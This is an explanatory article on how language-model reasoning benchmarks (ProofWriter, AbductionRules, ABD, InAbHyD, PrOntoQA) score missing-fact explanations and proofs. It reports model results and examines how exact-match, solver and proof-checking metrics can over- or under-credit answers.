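The dataset comes in increasingly difficult versions. The first keeps every sentence in a fixed position. Later versions shuffle the sentences and word each rule in one of 96 ways. The hardest version adds confounding rules that lead to the same conclusion but would need two or three missing facts instead of one. A model that picks a condition from one of these rules gives an incomplete explanation.

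These versions showed that a T5 model trained on the first version for animals had partly learned where the answer usually appeared. It scored 100% on its own test set, but 48.0% once the wording varied and 28.8% with the confounding rules. Training on more varied data mostly fixed this. A model trained on the hardest animal data and simpler data about people scored at least 99% on all six test sets.

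The scoring compares the output with the stored sentence character by character, which wrongly rejected many answers. A model trained on animals would write "The Bob is small" where the answer key had "Bob is small", and one such model scored 0% on questions about people. Its score rose to 34.4% when Young and colleagues accepted errors that left the meaning clear, and to 66.4% when they accepted any answer with the right attribute. A prover alone would not have solved this problem, because a program first has to turn the sentence into a formal fact, and a strict parser could also reject "The Bob". For future work, Young and colleagues suggest checking that the observation follows from the proposed explanation.

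### Scores in 2026

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, tested 11 models on both datasets. The test used 400 ProofWriter questions, 80 at each depth from 1 to 5, and 250 AbductionRules questions from the hardest animal set. The ProofWriter prompt asked for all single missing facts, one per line, or "None". The AbductionRules prompt asked for exactly one fact. Both told the model not to explain its reasoning. The table shows six of the models, with scores in percent.

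| Model | ProofWriter, perfect set | ProofWriter, F1 | AbductionRules, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 5.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.7 | 26.5 | 86.8 |
| Llama3.1 70B | 7.5 | 39.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.2 | 34.1 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 34.5 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 99.6 |

The strongest models have reached the ceiling on AbductionRules, but GPT-5.4 answered only about a fifth of the ProofWriter questions perfectly. Salimi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a ProofWriter question can have several correct answers, which makes an exact match harder to achieve. The ranking of models also depends on the metric. GPT-4o scores higher than Llama3.1 70B on perfect sets but lower on F1.

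T5-11B had trained on tens of thousands of these questions, while the newer models were given only an instruction, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse at this than a model from 2020. The survey's sample is also deeper than the original test set, but this explains little of the gap, because T5-11B's recall on the depth-5 data averages about 90% when all five depths are weighted equally.

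The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores. Tafjord and colleagues exclude the question itself as an answer, but the survey's prompt omits this rule. A model that followed the prompt literally could list "Dave is rough" among the facts that would make "Dave is rough" provable. Unless the scoring program removes that line, it marks the whole answer wrong.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, gives some idea of what happens when models can reason before answering. It combines 27 datasets and tests eight language models. It scores ProofWriter by exact match, on 50 questions with three attempts at each. The best score for a direct answer was 42.0%, from Gemma-4-31B, and it rose to 47.3% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Seven of the eight models improved with a chain of thought, but the strongest gained only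 a few points, and one question is worth two points.

The results for two smaller models are odd. A chain of thought raised Gemma-4-E2B's score from 15.3% to 52.7% but lowered the larger Gemma-4-E4B's from 39.3% to 17.3%. I suspect formatting is partly responsible, since exact match marks a correct fact as wrong if it is in an unexpected form. These scores are not directly comparable with the survey's because the samples differ. A random sample of ProofWriter's abduction questions would contain far more shallow questions, and more with the answer "None", than the survey's balanced sample.

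For most other free-form answers, *AbductionBench* uses an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, which compares the answer with a stored explanation and returns "correct" or "incorrect". These include answers to NeuLR, another missing-fact dataset, which a program could in principle have checked. Salimi and colleagues reviewed random samples of the judge's verdicts and revised its prompts, but they did not measure its accuracy systematically. They also note that formal checks and LLM judgements are not equally strong evidence.

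Scores can depend heavily on what the judge is asked. ART is a dataset of short everyday stories in which the model explains what happened between two observations. In *AbductionBench*, models averaged 84.5% on ART when they chose between supplied explanations, and 38.2% when they wrote their own and the judge compared these with the stored ones. *AbductionBench* argues that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. That is surely part of the reason for the gap, but a good explanation could also fail because it differs from the stored one. Rejecting it for that reason is the same problem as rejecting "Carol is big", but ART has no prover to settle the matter. In the survey, a judge decided whether each written explanation was valid without seeing a stored answer, and models scored between 64.6% and 94.0%. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and prompts were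 different.

The group's training study, *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), also did not use a prover. It included 400 AbductionRules questions in the training and validation data for four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked each model to reason step by step and then give one fact that would prove or disprove the query. To earn the correctness reward, this fact had to match the stored sentence, apart from capitalization and extra spaces.

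An LLM judge read the reasoning and assigned two further rewards. One of them gives zero to a model that assumes an explanation and then checks whether that explanation predicts the observation. This seems wrong to penalise in a missing-fact puzzle, because it is a sound way to test a candidate, and the prover did the same when it built ProofWriter's answer key.

The study's 11 test tasks include neither ProofWriter nor AbductionRules. The closest task is NeuLR, which replaces names and attributes with meaningless codes. Qwen3-4B scored 35.0% on 400 NeuLR questions before the training and 40.5% after.

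### A sufficient fact and the best explanation

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave abduction its logical form, described it in three lines, which the survey quotes. Someone observes a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. ProofWriter's check covers the second line by showing that the statement would follow if the missing fact were true. It does not show whether anyone should believe the missing fact. Gilbert Harman's 1965 account of inference to the best explanation requires more, because a hypothesis must explain the evidence better than its rivals do.

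"Dave is young", "Dave is smart" and "Dave is white" all pass the check, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them, though more evidence could. Under another rule in the theory, anyone who is rough and young is also blue, so if Dave were young, he would be blue. Learning that he is not blue would rule out "Dave is young" but not "Dave is smart". The task never supplies such evidence, and because a program assigned the attributes at random, a model can't use background knowledge to judge which is more likely. Some later benchmarks compare explanations by how economical they are.

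Outside such puzzles, a good explanation often fails the check. Salimi and colleagues give an example from ART in which Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily. The two hypotheses are that he made a wish with a penny and that he wished on a shooting star. The penny is the better explanation because people throw coins into fountains, but it does not entail that Brad would whistle. A prover given only the story would reject both hypotheses.

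## ABD and InAbHyD: scoring how economical an explanation is

In ProofWriter's abduction task, a model can add only a single fact, which can't be the statement it has to prove. When a model can write a more general explanation, a validity test can become trivial to pass. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives models a general rule that some objects break and asks them to describe the exceptions. A model can always pass the validity test by declaring every object an exception, because the rule then no longer applies to anything. ABD therefore also counts the exceptions, and fewer is better.

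InAbHyD, the benchmark from Sun and Saparov's *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), has a similar problem. Models tested on it have to explain observations, and an observation follows trivially from itself, so a model could simply repeat the observations as its hypotheses. Sun and Saparov therefore measure how many observations each hypothesis helps to explain.

### One formula for all the exceptions

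An ABD problem contains several small worlds. Each one has 9 to 12 objects, with facts about them stated in terms of two properties (P and Q) and two relations (R and S). The problem also contains a default, which is a rule that holds for normal objects:

∀x (φ(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → ψ(x))

This means that every object that satisfies φ and is not abnormal (Ab) also satisfies ψ. The model writes one formula, α(x), that defines "abnormal" for all the worlds. The formula can't name objects, so the model can't list the exceptions.

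The letters have no meaning in the benchmark, but one of its seven defaults is easier to follow with some invented meanings. Suppose the default is "anyone who mentors a trainee attends the meeting", and there are two worlds of four people:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee | Eve, Finn, Gus, Hal |
| Trainees | Cal, Dee | Finn, Gus |
| Mentoring | Ann and Ben mentor Cal; Cal mentors Dee | Eve mentors Finn; Finn mentors Gus |
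| At the meeting | Ann, Ben | Eve |

Cal and Finn break the default, so any valid formula has to mark at least those two. Four candidates compare like this:

| Who counts as an exception | World 1 | World 2 | Valid? | Exceptions above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 | No | n/a |
| Everyone | 4 | 4 | Yes | 6 |
| Anyone who mentors a trainee | 3 | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Trainees who mentor a trainee | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 |

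"Anyone who mentors a trainee" only repeats the default's condition. It is valid in any possible world because it exempts all the people the default would apply to. The same is true of "everyone", though "anyone who mentors a trainee" exempts fewer people.

A model could also write "anyone who mentors a trainee and misses the meeting", which would mark exactly the rule-breakers in every world without finding any pattern in who they are. ABD prevents this by not allowing the formula to use key symbols from the default's conclusion, in this case attendance.

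### Checking a formula when facts are missing

In 195 of the 600 problems, the model receives every fact, and any unlisted fact counts as false. The checker finds which objects the formula marks, then tests whether the default holds for the rest.

The other problems hide some of the facts about relations. Suppose Ben missed the meeting, and World 1 does not reveal whether he mentors Cal. If he does, he breaks the default. ABD has two ways of handling this, and the solver Z3 decides validity in both:

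- In the partial regime (243 problems), a formula is valid if the default holds for at least one way of filling in the hidden facts. Z3 treats each hidden fact as a variable and looks for values that satisfy the default. "Trainees who mentor a trainee" passes, because Z3 can assume that Ben doesn't mentor Cal.
- In the skeptical regime (162 problems), the default has to hold for every way of filling them in. Z3 looks for values that break the default, and the formula is valid only if there are none. "Trainees who mentor a trainee" fails, because Ben might mentor Cal and the formula does not mark him.

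The cost of a formula in a world is the number of objects it marks. If that number depends on hidden facts, the partial regime uses the best case in which the default holds, and the skeptical regime uses the worst case. The score is the gap between the formula's cost and a lower bound, summed over the worlds W:

Gap(α) = Σ cost_W(α) − Σ OptCost(W)

OptCost(W) is the smallest number of exceptions that makes the default hold in W when Z3 can choose any objects as exceptions. Batzoglou reports the gap per world, so "everyone" in the example has a gap of 3.

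This bound can overstate a model's shortfall, because Z3 chooses objects separately in each world and doesn't need a formula that describes them. Suppose nothing is hidden in World 1 and Ben missed the meeting. Z3 would mark Ben and Cal. But Ann and Ben are identical in every respect that a formula may mention, since neither is a trainee and both mentor only Cal. Any formula that marks Ben also marks Ann, so even the best possible formula marks three people in that world, a gap of one exception.

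The benchmark's planted rules limit how much this matters. Batzoglou built each problem around a planted rule that is valid in all its worlds, and these rules average about 0.5 to 0.7 exceptions per world above the bound. If a model marks more objects as exceptions than the planted rule does, it could have avoided the excess. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.05 exceptions per world above the bound and 0.51 above the planted rules, so it could have avoided at least 0.51 of the 1.05, just under half.

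The main text and an appendix give inconsistent definitions of the bound in the skeptical regime. The main text lets Z3 choose new exceptions for each way of filling in the hidden facts, and takes the largest number needed. The appendix requires one fixed set of exceptions that works in every case. A good formula can mark different objects in different cases, so it might never mark as many as the fixed set contains, in which case the appendix version is not a true lower bound.

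### Eleven models on 600 problems

Batzoglou tested eleven models between January and March 2026, so newer models may well do better. Each model had one attempt per problem. The table shows eight of the eleven models. Formula size counts every operator, symbol and variable, so "trainees who mentor a trainee" has a size of 11. The last column covers worlds that the models did not see.

| Model | Valid formulas (%) | Gap per world | Average size of valid formulas | Valid formulas that stayed valid on new worlds (%) |
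|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 1.05 | 14.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0 | 1.30 | 12.3 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9 | 1.55 | 10.8 | 83.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2 | 1.51 | 11.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2 | 1.25 | 22.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2 | 0.42 | 65.9 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5 | 1.84 | 11.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 3.04 | 6.9 | 73.9 |

A program that always answered "everything is an exception" would give a valid answer to all 600 problems, which no model did. The program's gap would be almost nine exceptions per world on the fully observed problems. The prompt includes a formula of this kind as an example of a valid but wasteful answer, yet GPT-4o wrote a valid formula only a fifth of the time.

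The five models with over 90% validity marked about 1 to 1.5 more objects per world than the bound, which is a large excess because the bound averages less than 1.5. GPT-5.4 came much closer to the bound, but its formulas were several times as long. On the fully and partially observed problems, it marked fewer objects than the planted rule in 57% of its valid answers, and the formulas that did so had an average size of 90.

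### What the solver can't see in the worlds it checks

Each problem also has five held-out worlds, which the model never sees. Batzoglou generated them in the same way as the shown worlds and made sure that the planted rule was valid in them. Only the shown worlds include some that Batzoglou added specifically to defeat simple shortcuts.

Z3 checks a formula exactly on the worlds it receives, but the formula can be valid there by coincidence. Each world has only about ten objects, so a long formula can pick out the rule-breakers by accidental details, and even a short one can rely on a coincidence. In one partial problem, Gemini 3 marked any object that has relation R to something with property P but does not have P itself. This formula was valid in all eight shown worlds, with a cost of 17, but failed in all five held-out worlds because some of the objects that had to be exceptions there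 did have P. GPT-4o wrote the same formula without the final condition, which had a cost of 22 and stayed valid in all five held-out worlds.

Across models, formulas no longer than the planted rule stayed valid on the held-out worlds 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer ones. Some of this advantage may come from short formulas that are trivially valid rather than ones that capture the real pattern. GPT-4o's formula in this example is just the default's own condition, the equivalent of "anyone who mentors a trainee", and it could not have failed in any world. Kimi K2 Thinking's formulas stayed valid very often and had a large gap, which would fit this explanation.

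The gap on held-out worlds helps to separate the two cases. Among formulas that were valid on both sets of worlds, it was usually about one exception per world higher on the held-out set. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how the pattern differs between regimes:

| Regime | Valid on shown worlds (%) | Valid on held-out worlds (%) | Rise in gap, if valid on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 87 | 1.34 |
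| Partial | 98 | 51 | 0.92 |
| Skeptical | 99 | 49 | 0.25 |

Batzoglou describes rising cost as the main failure in the full and partial regimes, and invalid formulas as the main failure in the skeptical regime. Opus doesn't fit this description in the partial regime, where almost half its formulas became invalid.

A companion benchmark, *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026), gives cleaner evidence about length. It uses similar worlds but labels the objects that belong to an unknown concept, and the model has to write a formula that matches the labels. In the fully observed version, the formula must match the labels exactly in every world, so a formula that marks every object fails. Formulas about as long as the planted one matched 77% to 98% of held-out worlds, depending on the model, while longer formulas matched 7% to 73%.

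Long formulas might be more common on hard problems, so Batzoglou compared correct formulas for the same problem, leaving out any that were identical to the planted one. Compact formulas matched 86.9% of held-out worlds, and bloated ones matched 12.5%. This is strong evidence that a long formula is usually overfitted in these worlds. It doesn't show that simple explanations are more often true in general, because the planted formulas that generated the labels were fairly short.

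Held-out cases also help when a problem has no single right answer. *GEAR* (2025) scores sets of hypotheses without comparing them to a stored answer, partly by whether they make meaningful predictions on unseen inputs.

### InAbHyD: rules missing from a family tree of concepts

InAbHyD's problems are in English, and their worlds are trees of made-up concepts. A program builds a complete tree, hides some of its statements, and generates observations that those statements would explain. The model sees the incomplete tree and the observations, and has to propose the missing statements.

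In one example, slightly reworded, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. All three are rainy. The hidden statement is "Dalpists are rainy". Other problems hide which concept an individual belongs to, or the fact that one concept is a kind of another. Sun and Saparov classify inferring a property as induction, inferring an individual's concept as abduction, and inferring a link between concepts as both.

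Of the two accuracy measures, strong accuracy requires the model's hypotheses to match the hidden statements exactly, while weak accuracy requires only that they explain every observation. A model could pass the weak test by repeating the observations "Amy is rainy", "Pamela is rainy" and "Jerry is rainy", since each statement explains itself.

The quality score is meant to expose such answers. Let n(h) be the number of times the proofs of the observations use hypothesis h. If H is the model's set of hypotheses and H* is the hidden set, then:

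q(H) = [Σ n(h) over H ÷ |H|] / [Σ n(h) over H* ÷ |H*|]

The score is the average number of uses per hypothesis in the model's answer, divided by the same average for the hidden set. It is zero if any observation remains unexplained. "Dalpists are rainy" appears in three proofs, so it scores 3/3 = 1. Repeating the observations gives three hypotheses with one use each, which scores 1/3. The answer "Rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy" also scores 1/3, because it generalises a little but still averages one use per hypothesis. In Sun and Saparov's larger example, the model proposes five hypotheses with ten uses in total, while the three hidden statements have nine, so the score is (10/5) / (9/3) = 0.67.

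### Many explanations, few good ones

Sun and Saparov tested seven models on 100 problems in each setting. When only one statement was missing from the simplest trees, which have a height of 1, every model scored above 80% on both accuracy measures.

Problems with several missing statements were much harder. From height 1 to height 2, the average number of missing statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, but accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. At height 4, the average problem has 47 statements in the tree, 20 observations and 6.6 missing statements. All the models still explained every observation in at least 20% of these problems, but their strong accuracy and quality scores were extremely low.

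The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B on all three measures. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on the shallower trees, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew. Even these stronger models found an explanation more often than they found the economical one.

Eight worked examples in the prompt improved strong accuracy and quality on trees of height 3 and 4, but only if the examples used trees as tall as the one in the question. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on InAbHyD problems raised its strong accuracy by 11 points at height 1 and by 1.5 points at height 4.

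Sun and Saparov read 200 responses to study the mistakes, then used GPT-4o to classify the rest. The most common error at every height was adding unnecessary hypotheses. For example, one model correctly proposed that every gomper is rainy, then added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows because dropants are a kind of gomper. Models also reversed rules, repeated observations and mentioned concepts that were not in the problem.

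### Two measures of simplicity that pull in opposite directions

ABD favours narrow explanations because a broader definition of "abnormal" marks more objects, whereas InAbHyD's quality score favours broad ones because a broader hypothesis can explain more observations. Both preferences suit their tasks, but neither measure captures everything people mean by a simple explanation.

The quality score does not penalise hypotheses for being too general. In one of Sun and Saparov's examples, Nicole, Sharon and Raymond are gergits, gergits are a kind of dalpist, and all three people are moderate. The hidden statement is "Every gergit is moderate". But "Every dalpist is moderate" also explains the three observations with one hypothesis, so it should get the same quality score, although strong accuracy counts it as wrong. The evidence arguably favours the narrower rule because no other dalpists are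 known to be moderate, but counting hypotheses does not capture this reason for caution.

ABD's gap ignores formula length, which Batzoglou reports separately. Claude Opus 4.6 needed 0.63 more exceptions per world than GPT-5.4, but its formulas were less than a quarter as long. ABD does not specify how many extra symbols are worth using to avoid one exception, so there is no way to decide which model gave the simpler explanations.

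A formula's length also depends on the language it is written in. ABD's language has no symbol for "if", so a model has to write "if A then B" as "not A, or B", which takes an extra symbol. Some formulas that look bloated in ABD's language would be much shorter in one with a single symbol for "exactly one". InAbHyD mostly avoids this problem because its hypotheses are all short sentences of a few fixed kinds. Counting each hypothesis as one unit is still a choice, though, as is giving zero to an answer that explains 19 out of 20 observations.

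Sun and Saparov defend their measure with a Bayesian argument, in which the best explanation is the one with the highest probability given the observations. They assume that theories with fewer basic statements are more probable to begin with, so the argument can't justify that preference. They also asked three people to choose the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 problems. The quality score agreed with the majority choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length and 33% for guessing. Some agreement was to be expected, because the three had been told to prefer concise hypotheses, but the comparison with the length rule suggests that counting uses comes closer to people's idea of an economical explanation than counting words.

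## PrOntoQA: turning a chain of thought into a proof

InAbHyD's trees of made-up concepts resemble those of PrOntoQA, a 2022 benchmark by Saparov and He. PrOntoQA tests deduction, so the prompt contains every fact the model needs. The model reads a short description of a hierarchy, writes out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, and answers a true-or-false question. A program then translates the sentences into logic and checks them. ProofWriter inspired the benchmark, but PrOntoQA needs no special proof notation, so it can test any model that can imitate a few worked examples.

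### Sentences that a program can read back

A program makes each question in four steps:

1. It builds a hierarchy of 3 to 10 concepts, where each concept is a kind of the next one up. Some concepts also get a property.
2. It places an individual in one of the concepts and climbs the hierarchy for a set number of steps, called hops. Each hop is one use of modus ponens.
3. It turns each formula into English with a small grammar. For example, ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)) becomes "All cats are carnivores" or "Every cat is a carnivore".
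4. It asks about either the conclusion or the conclusion's negation, with equal probability.

In the main example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are not herbivorous. Carnivores are also mammals, and further sentences describe mammals, vertebrates and animals. The question is whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. The gold proof is:

1. Fae is a cat (given).
2. Cats are carnivores (given).
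3. So Fae is a carnivore.
4. Carnivores are not herbivorous (given).
5. So Fae is not herbivorous.

PrOntoQA generates its sentences from a grammar small enough that a parser can translate them back into logic, turning "Fae is a carnivore" into carnivore(fae). Eight solved questions in the prompt show the model what kind of sentences to write. If the parser can't interpret a sentence, that step counts as wrong, so a model would get no credit for writing "Being a cat, Fae must eat meat." A later benchmark, LogicGraph, uses a language model for the translation instead.

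The first version of the questions allowed a shortcut. If the question was whether Sally is a vertebrate, only one sentence in the puzzle mentioned vertebrates, and a model could copy the answer from it without working out what Sally is. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training on human feedback, got almost every answer right this way. Saparov and He therefore added a distractor sentence, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", about a concept unconnected to the rest of the hierarchy.

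### Three labels for each step

The checker gives each step three labels:

- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules that the gold proofs use, which amount to stating a premise and applying modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs a stronger rule. The only one the checker looks for is combining two general statements into a third. Any other step is invalid.
- **Atomicity.** A step is atomic if it takes exactly one application of a rule, and non-atomic if it skips something.
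- **Utility.** A step is misleading if its premises belong to the gold proof but its conclusion does not. Otherwise its utility label is "correct".

The table applies these labels to Fae's question.

| What the model writes | Labels |
|---|---|
| "Fae is a carnivore", after stating that Fae is a cat and that cats are carnivores | Strictly valid, atomic, correct |
| "Fae is a mammal", after establishing that Fae is a carnivore and stating that carnivores are mammals | Strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
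| "Fae is a carnivore", straight after "Fae is a cat" | Strictly valid, non-atomic, correct |
| "Every cat is not herbivorous" | Broadly valid, correct |
| "Every cat is a mammal" | Broadly valid, misleading |
| "Every carnivore is a cat" | Invalid |

Saparov and He call the kind of step in the first row canonical. The step in the second row is a sound deduction, but nothing about mammals helps to prove that Fae is not herbivorous. An ordinary proof checker would accept both steps.

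The utility label marks only the step that leaves the gold proof, not the steps that follow from it. If the model continues from "Fae is a mammal" to "Fae is a vertebrate", the new step is just as useless, but it does not count as misleading because its premises are already outside the gold proof.

### Four measures of proof accuracy

A proof counts as correct if its steps include a path from the premises to the conclusion. The four measures differ in which steps the path may contain:

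| Measure | Steps allowed on the path | Allows "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore"? | Allows "Every cat is not herbivorous"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Canonical steps only | No | No |
| Skip | Also strictly valid steps that leave something out | Yes | No |
| Broad | Also broadly valid steps | No | Yes |
| Valid | All of these | Yes | Yes |

Steps off the path don't affect the result, even if they are invalid. This is reasonable up to a point, since a person can also try a bad idea, drop it and still finish with a good proof. But Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, describe a bad proof that passes if the checker tests only validity:

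1. Fae is a cat and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore.
2. Carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal.
3. Mammals are not herbivorous.
4. So Fae is not herbivorous.

The model made up line 3, and the checker rejects it. The checker still accepts line 4, because it searches the whole puzzle for support and finds the statement that carnivores are not herbivorous. The conclusion has a valid path, but the model didn't give it.

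In Saparov and He's published pseudocode, this search for support can chain together any number of the puzzle's rules. A proof consisting only of "Fae is not herbivorous" would therefore pass under the valid measure, just as it would with a solver that sees the whole puzzle.

### Sound steps and wrong turns in 2022

Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and several sizes of InstructGPT in September 2022, with 400 questions in each of 48 experiments. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance, so most of the results are about that model.

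The model did well on problems with one and three hops. At five hops, the order of the sentences in the puzzle began to matter. The model did better when they followed the order of the proof steps, and when they were in reverse order, its valid proof accuracy on made-up concepts was only 54.5%.

Most individual steps were sound even at five hops. With made-up concepts, 93.2% were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. (These add up to 101.5%, so at least one figure is slightly off or the categories overlap.) A five-hop gold proof has 11 sentences, so if invalid steps occurred independently at that rate, about half of all proofs of that length would contain one. We therefore can't tell from the share of valid steps whether the model failed because it took an invalid step or because it chose the wrong valid one.

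The order of the mistakes is better evidence. Saparov and He identified the first non-canonical step in each incorrect proof. In the largest model, that step was most often valid and atomic but misleading, and much less often invalid. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first by making an invalid step or skipping one.

In one failure, a wrong turn led InstructGPT to a false statement. The question was whether Polly is angry, and the correct proof moves up the hierarchy from impus to yumpus, then uses the rule that yumpuses are angry. InstructGPT reached "Polly is a yumpus" but didn't apply that rule. It continued through four more concepts to the end of the hierarchy, then invented the rule that wumpuses are not angry. A count of invalid steps would include only the invented rule, although the model had left the correct proof several lines earlier.

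The model sometimes returned to the correct proof after a misleading step, but this became less likely the longer it had strayed. Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 questions each. Sampling 40 chains of thought per question and choosing the proof with the most combined support gave an accuracy of 56%. Including examples in the prompt that explored a wrong branch and then backed out of it gave 55%. Neither differs significantly from 54.5%. In Polly's case, the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong proof than to the right one, so picking its most probable proof would not have helped.

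### True, false and fictional hierarchies

Saparov and He also varied whether the hierarchies were fictional, true or false. The fictional ones use invented words such as "wumpus". The true ones use real concepts and agree with the real world, as in Fae's case. The false ones use real concepts arranged at random, which can produce statements like "All mammals are cats".

InstructGPT did much better on the true hierarchies, where its accuracy did not fall as proofs grew from three hops to five. It did about equally well on the fictional and false hierarchies, scoring slightly lower on the false ones. So it could reason about made-up concepts, but real-world knowledge gave it a large advantage.

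Saparov and He suggest that the model used this knowledge to skip hops. This is a problem for the looser measures. A model that writes "Fae is a mammal" straight after "Fae is a cat" may have derived it from the puzzle or already known that cats are mammals, and the checker treats both cases alike. With a fictional hierarchy, the model has no such facts to recall, so a skipped step is better evidence that it made the deduction.

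### Why answer accuracy tracked the looser measures

Across the 48 experiments, answer accuracy correlated well with the skip and valid measures, and poorly with the strict and broad ones. Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy is an appropriate measure of reasoning in this setting, and that the most permissive proof measure is the best of the four. If so, checking proofs adds little to checking answers, which takes much less work.

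However, the two conclusions depend on each other, because the proof measure is used to justify relying on answers and is itself preferred because it agrees with them. Some of that agreement also follows from how the two are scored. If a model ends its reasoning with "Fae is not herbivorous" and then answers "True", the answer is right exactly when that last sentence follows from the puzzle. The valid measure accepts the proof under the same condition, whatever the earlier lines contain.

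The results fit this explanation. Saparov and He call the five-hop accuracy of 54.5% close to chance, but chance is 50% only when there are two possible answers. A model could not write a sound 11-sentence proof half the time by guessing.

Guessing should open up a gap between answers and a stricter proof measure. If a model proves a share *p* of the conclusions and guesses on the rest, then:

answer accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)/2

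A model that can prove 60% of the conclusions and guesses true or false on the rest would get 80% of the answers right on average. If it could prove 98%, the two scores would differ by only one point, so the choice of measure matters less when scores are high.

That calculation assumes the model has no better method than guessing. If it has one, the gap can be much larger. On the puzzles without distractors, InstructGPT could get nearly every answer right without deducing anything. PRover's answers on RuleTaker were also correct far more often than its proofs.

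A model may also answer without writing any reasoning. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, tested GPT-4 in December 2023 on PrOntoQA questions of one to three hops, with false hierarchies and distractors. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, GPT-4's responses averaged 1.8 tokens, little more than the word "True" or "False", yet 83% of its answers were right. That is well above chance, so it must have done some useful processing, but there was no proof to check. Its accuracy was 75% when they told it to think step by step, and 94% when they added a solved example.

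Answers and proofs are therefore most likely to agree when the puzzle has no shortcuts, its concepts are fictional, and the model writes out its reasoning. Their agreement is informative only if the proof measure does not give credit for the final sentence alone.

### PrOntoQA-OOD: more rules and larger proofs

PrOntoQA uses only modus ponens. Saparov and colleagues extended it in 2023 to see whether models could write proofs unlike the examples in their prompts. They called the new version PrOntoQA-OOD, where OOD stands for "out of demonstration". It has six rules:

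- Modus ponens, as before.
- Joining two statements: Alex is a cat and Alex is orange, so Alex is a cat and orange.
- Splitting a joint statement: Alex is a cat and orange, so Alex is orange.
- Adding an alternative: Alex is a cat, so Alex is a cat or orange.
- Proof by cases: Alex is a cat or a dog, and would be warm-blooded either way, so Alex is warm-blooded.
- Proof by contradiction: if Alex were a mammal, Alex would not be cold-blooded. But Alex is cold-blooded, so Alex is not a mammal.

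The model now receives a statement to prove instead of a true-or-false question, so only the proof can earn credit. The checker now also requires each step to use the line immediately before it as a premise. This blocks the bad proof about Fae, whose last line comes right after the invented rule about mammals. The checker is lenient about the order of joined statements, and it accepts two extra rules that models tend to use.

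Saparov and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5. When the prompt contained examples of the rule being tested, most of the models used it reasonably well. FLAN-T5, the smallest at 11 billion parameters, managed only modus ponens and splitting. When the examples covered every rule except the one being tested, the models could still join, split and add alternatives, and to some extent use modus ponens. They could not do proof by cases or proof by contradiction, which both require supposing something and seeing what follows. GPT-3.5 still solved many of the contradiction problems by using modus tollens, which goes directly from "all dogs are mammals" and "Alex is not a mammal" to "Alex is not a dog".

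One of GPT-3.5's failures shows the difficulty of proof by cases. The puzzle states that Max is a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, and that every tumpus, rompus and lempus is a gorpus. A correct proof supposes each possibility in turn and concludes that Max is a gorpus. GPT-3.5 instead asserted that Max is a tumpus, which does not follow from the puzzle.

The other tests concerned the size and mixture of proofs:

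- **Depth.** With examples of depth 2, accuracy fell as the test proofs grew to depth 5. It mostly fell with deeper examples too, so the longer proofs were harder in themselves.
- **Width**, which is the number of premises a step combines. The models could split longer joint statements than they had seen, but only GPT-3.5 could build longer ones.
- **Mixed proofs**, which use several rules. In all but three experiments, examples of the separate rules worked about as well as examples of mixed proofs. PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes did better with the separate rules.

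These results suggest that the models could combine familiar rules more easily than use an unfamiliar one. But each model answered only 100 questions per rule, and the limit on prompt length kept the mixed proofs fairly small.

### What newer models score

McGinness and Baumgartner's follow-up, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), reports near-perfect accuracy on PrOntoQA for two of the strongest models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The questions took one to three hops and again included false hierarchies and distractors. Three models with under 15 billion parameters also scored close to perfect when they only translated the questions and the solver Z3 did the deduction.

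The follow-up also checked the written reasoning. McGinness and Baumgartner wrote 118 search patterns to find the steps of the gold proof in each response, because the original parser would have rejected free phrasing. They also reviewed 835 responses by hand. A response was complete if it contained every gold step, and faithful if the steps came in the order the prompt asked for. Meeting these criteria doesn't establish that the rest of the response is valid.

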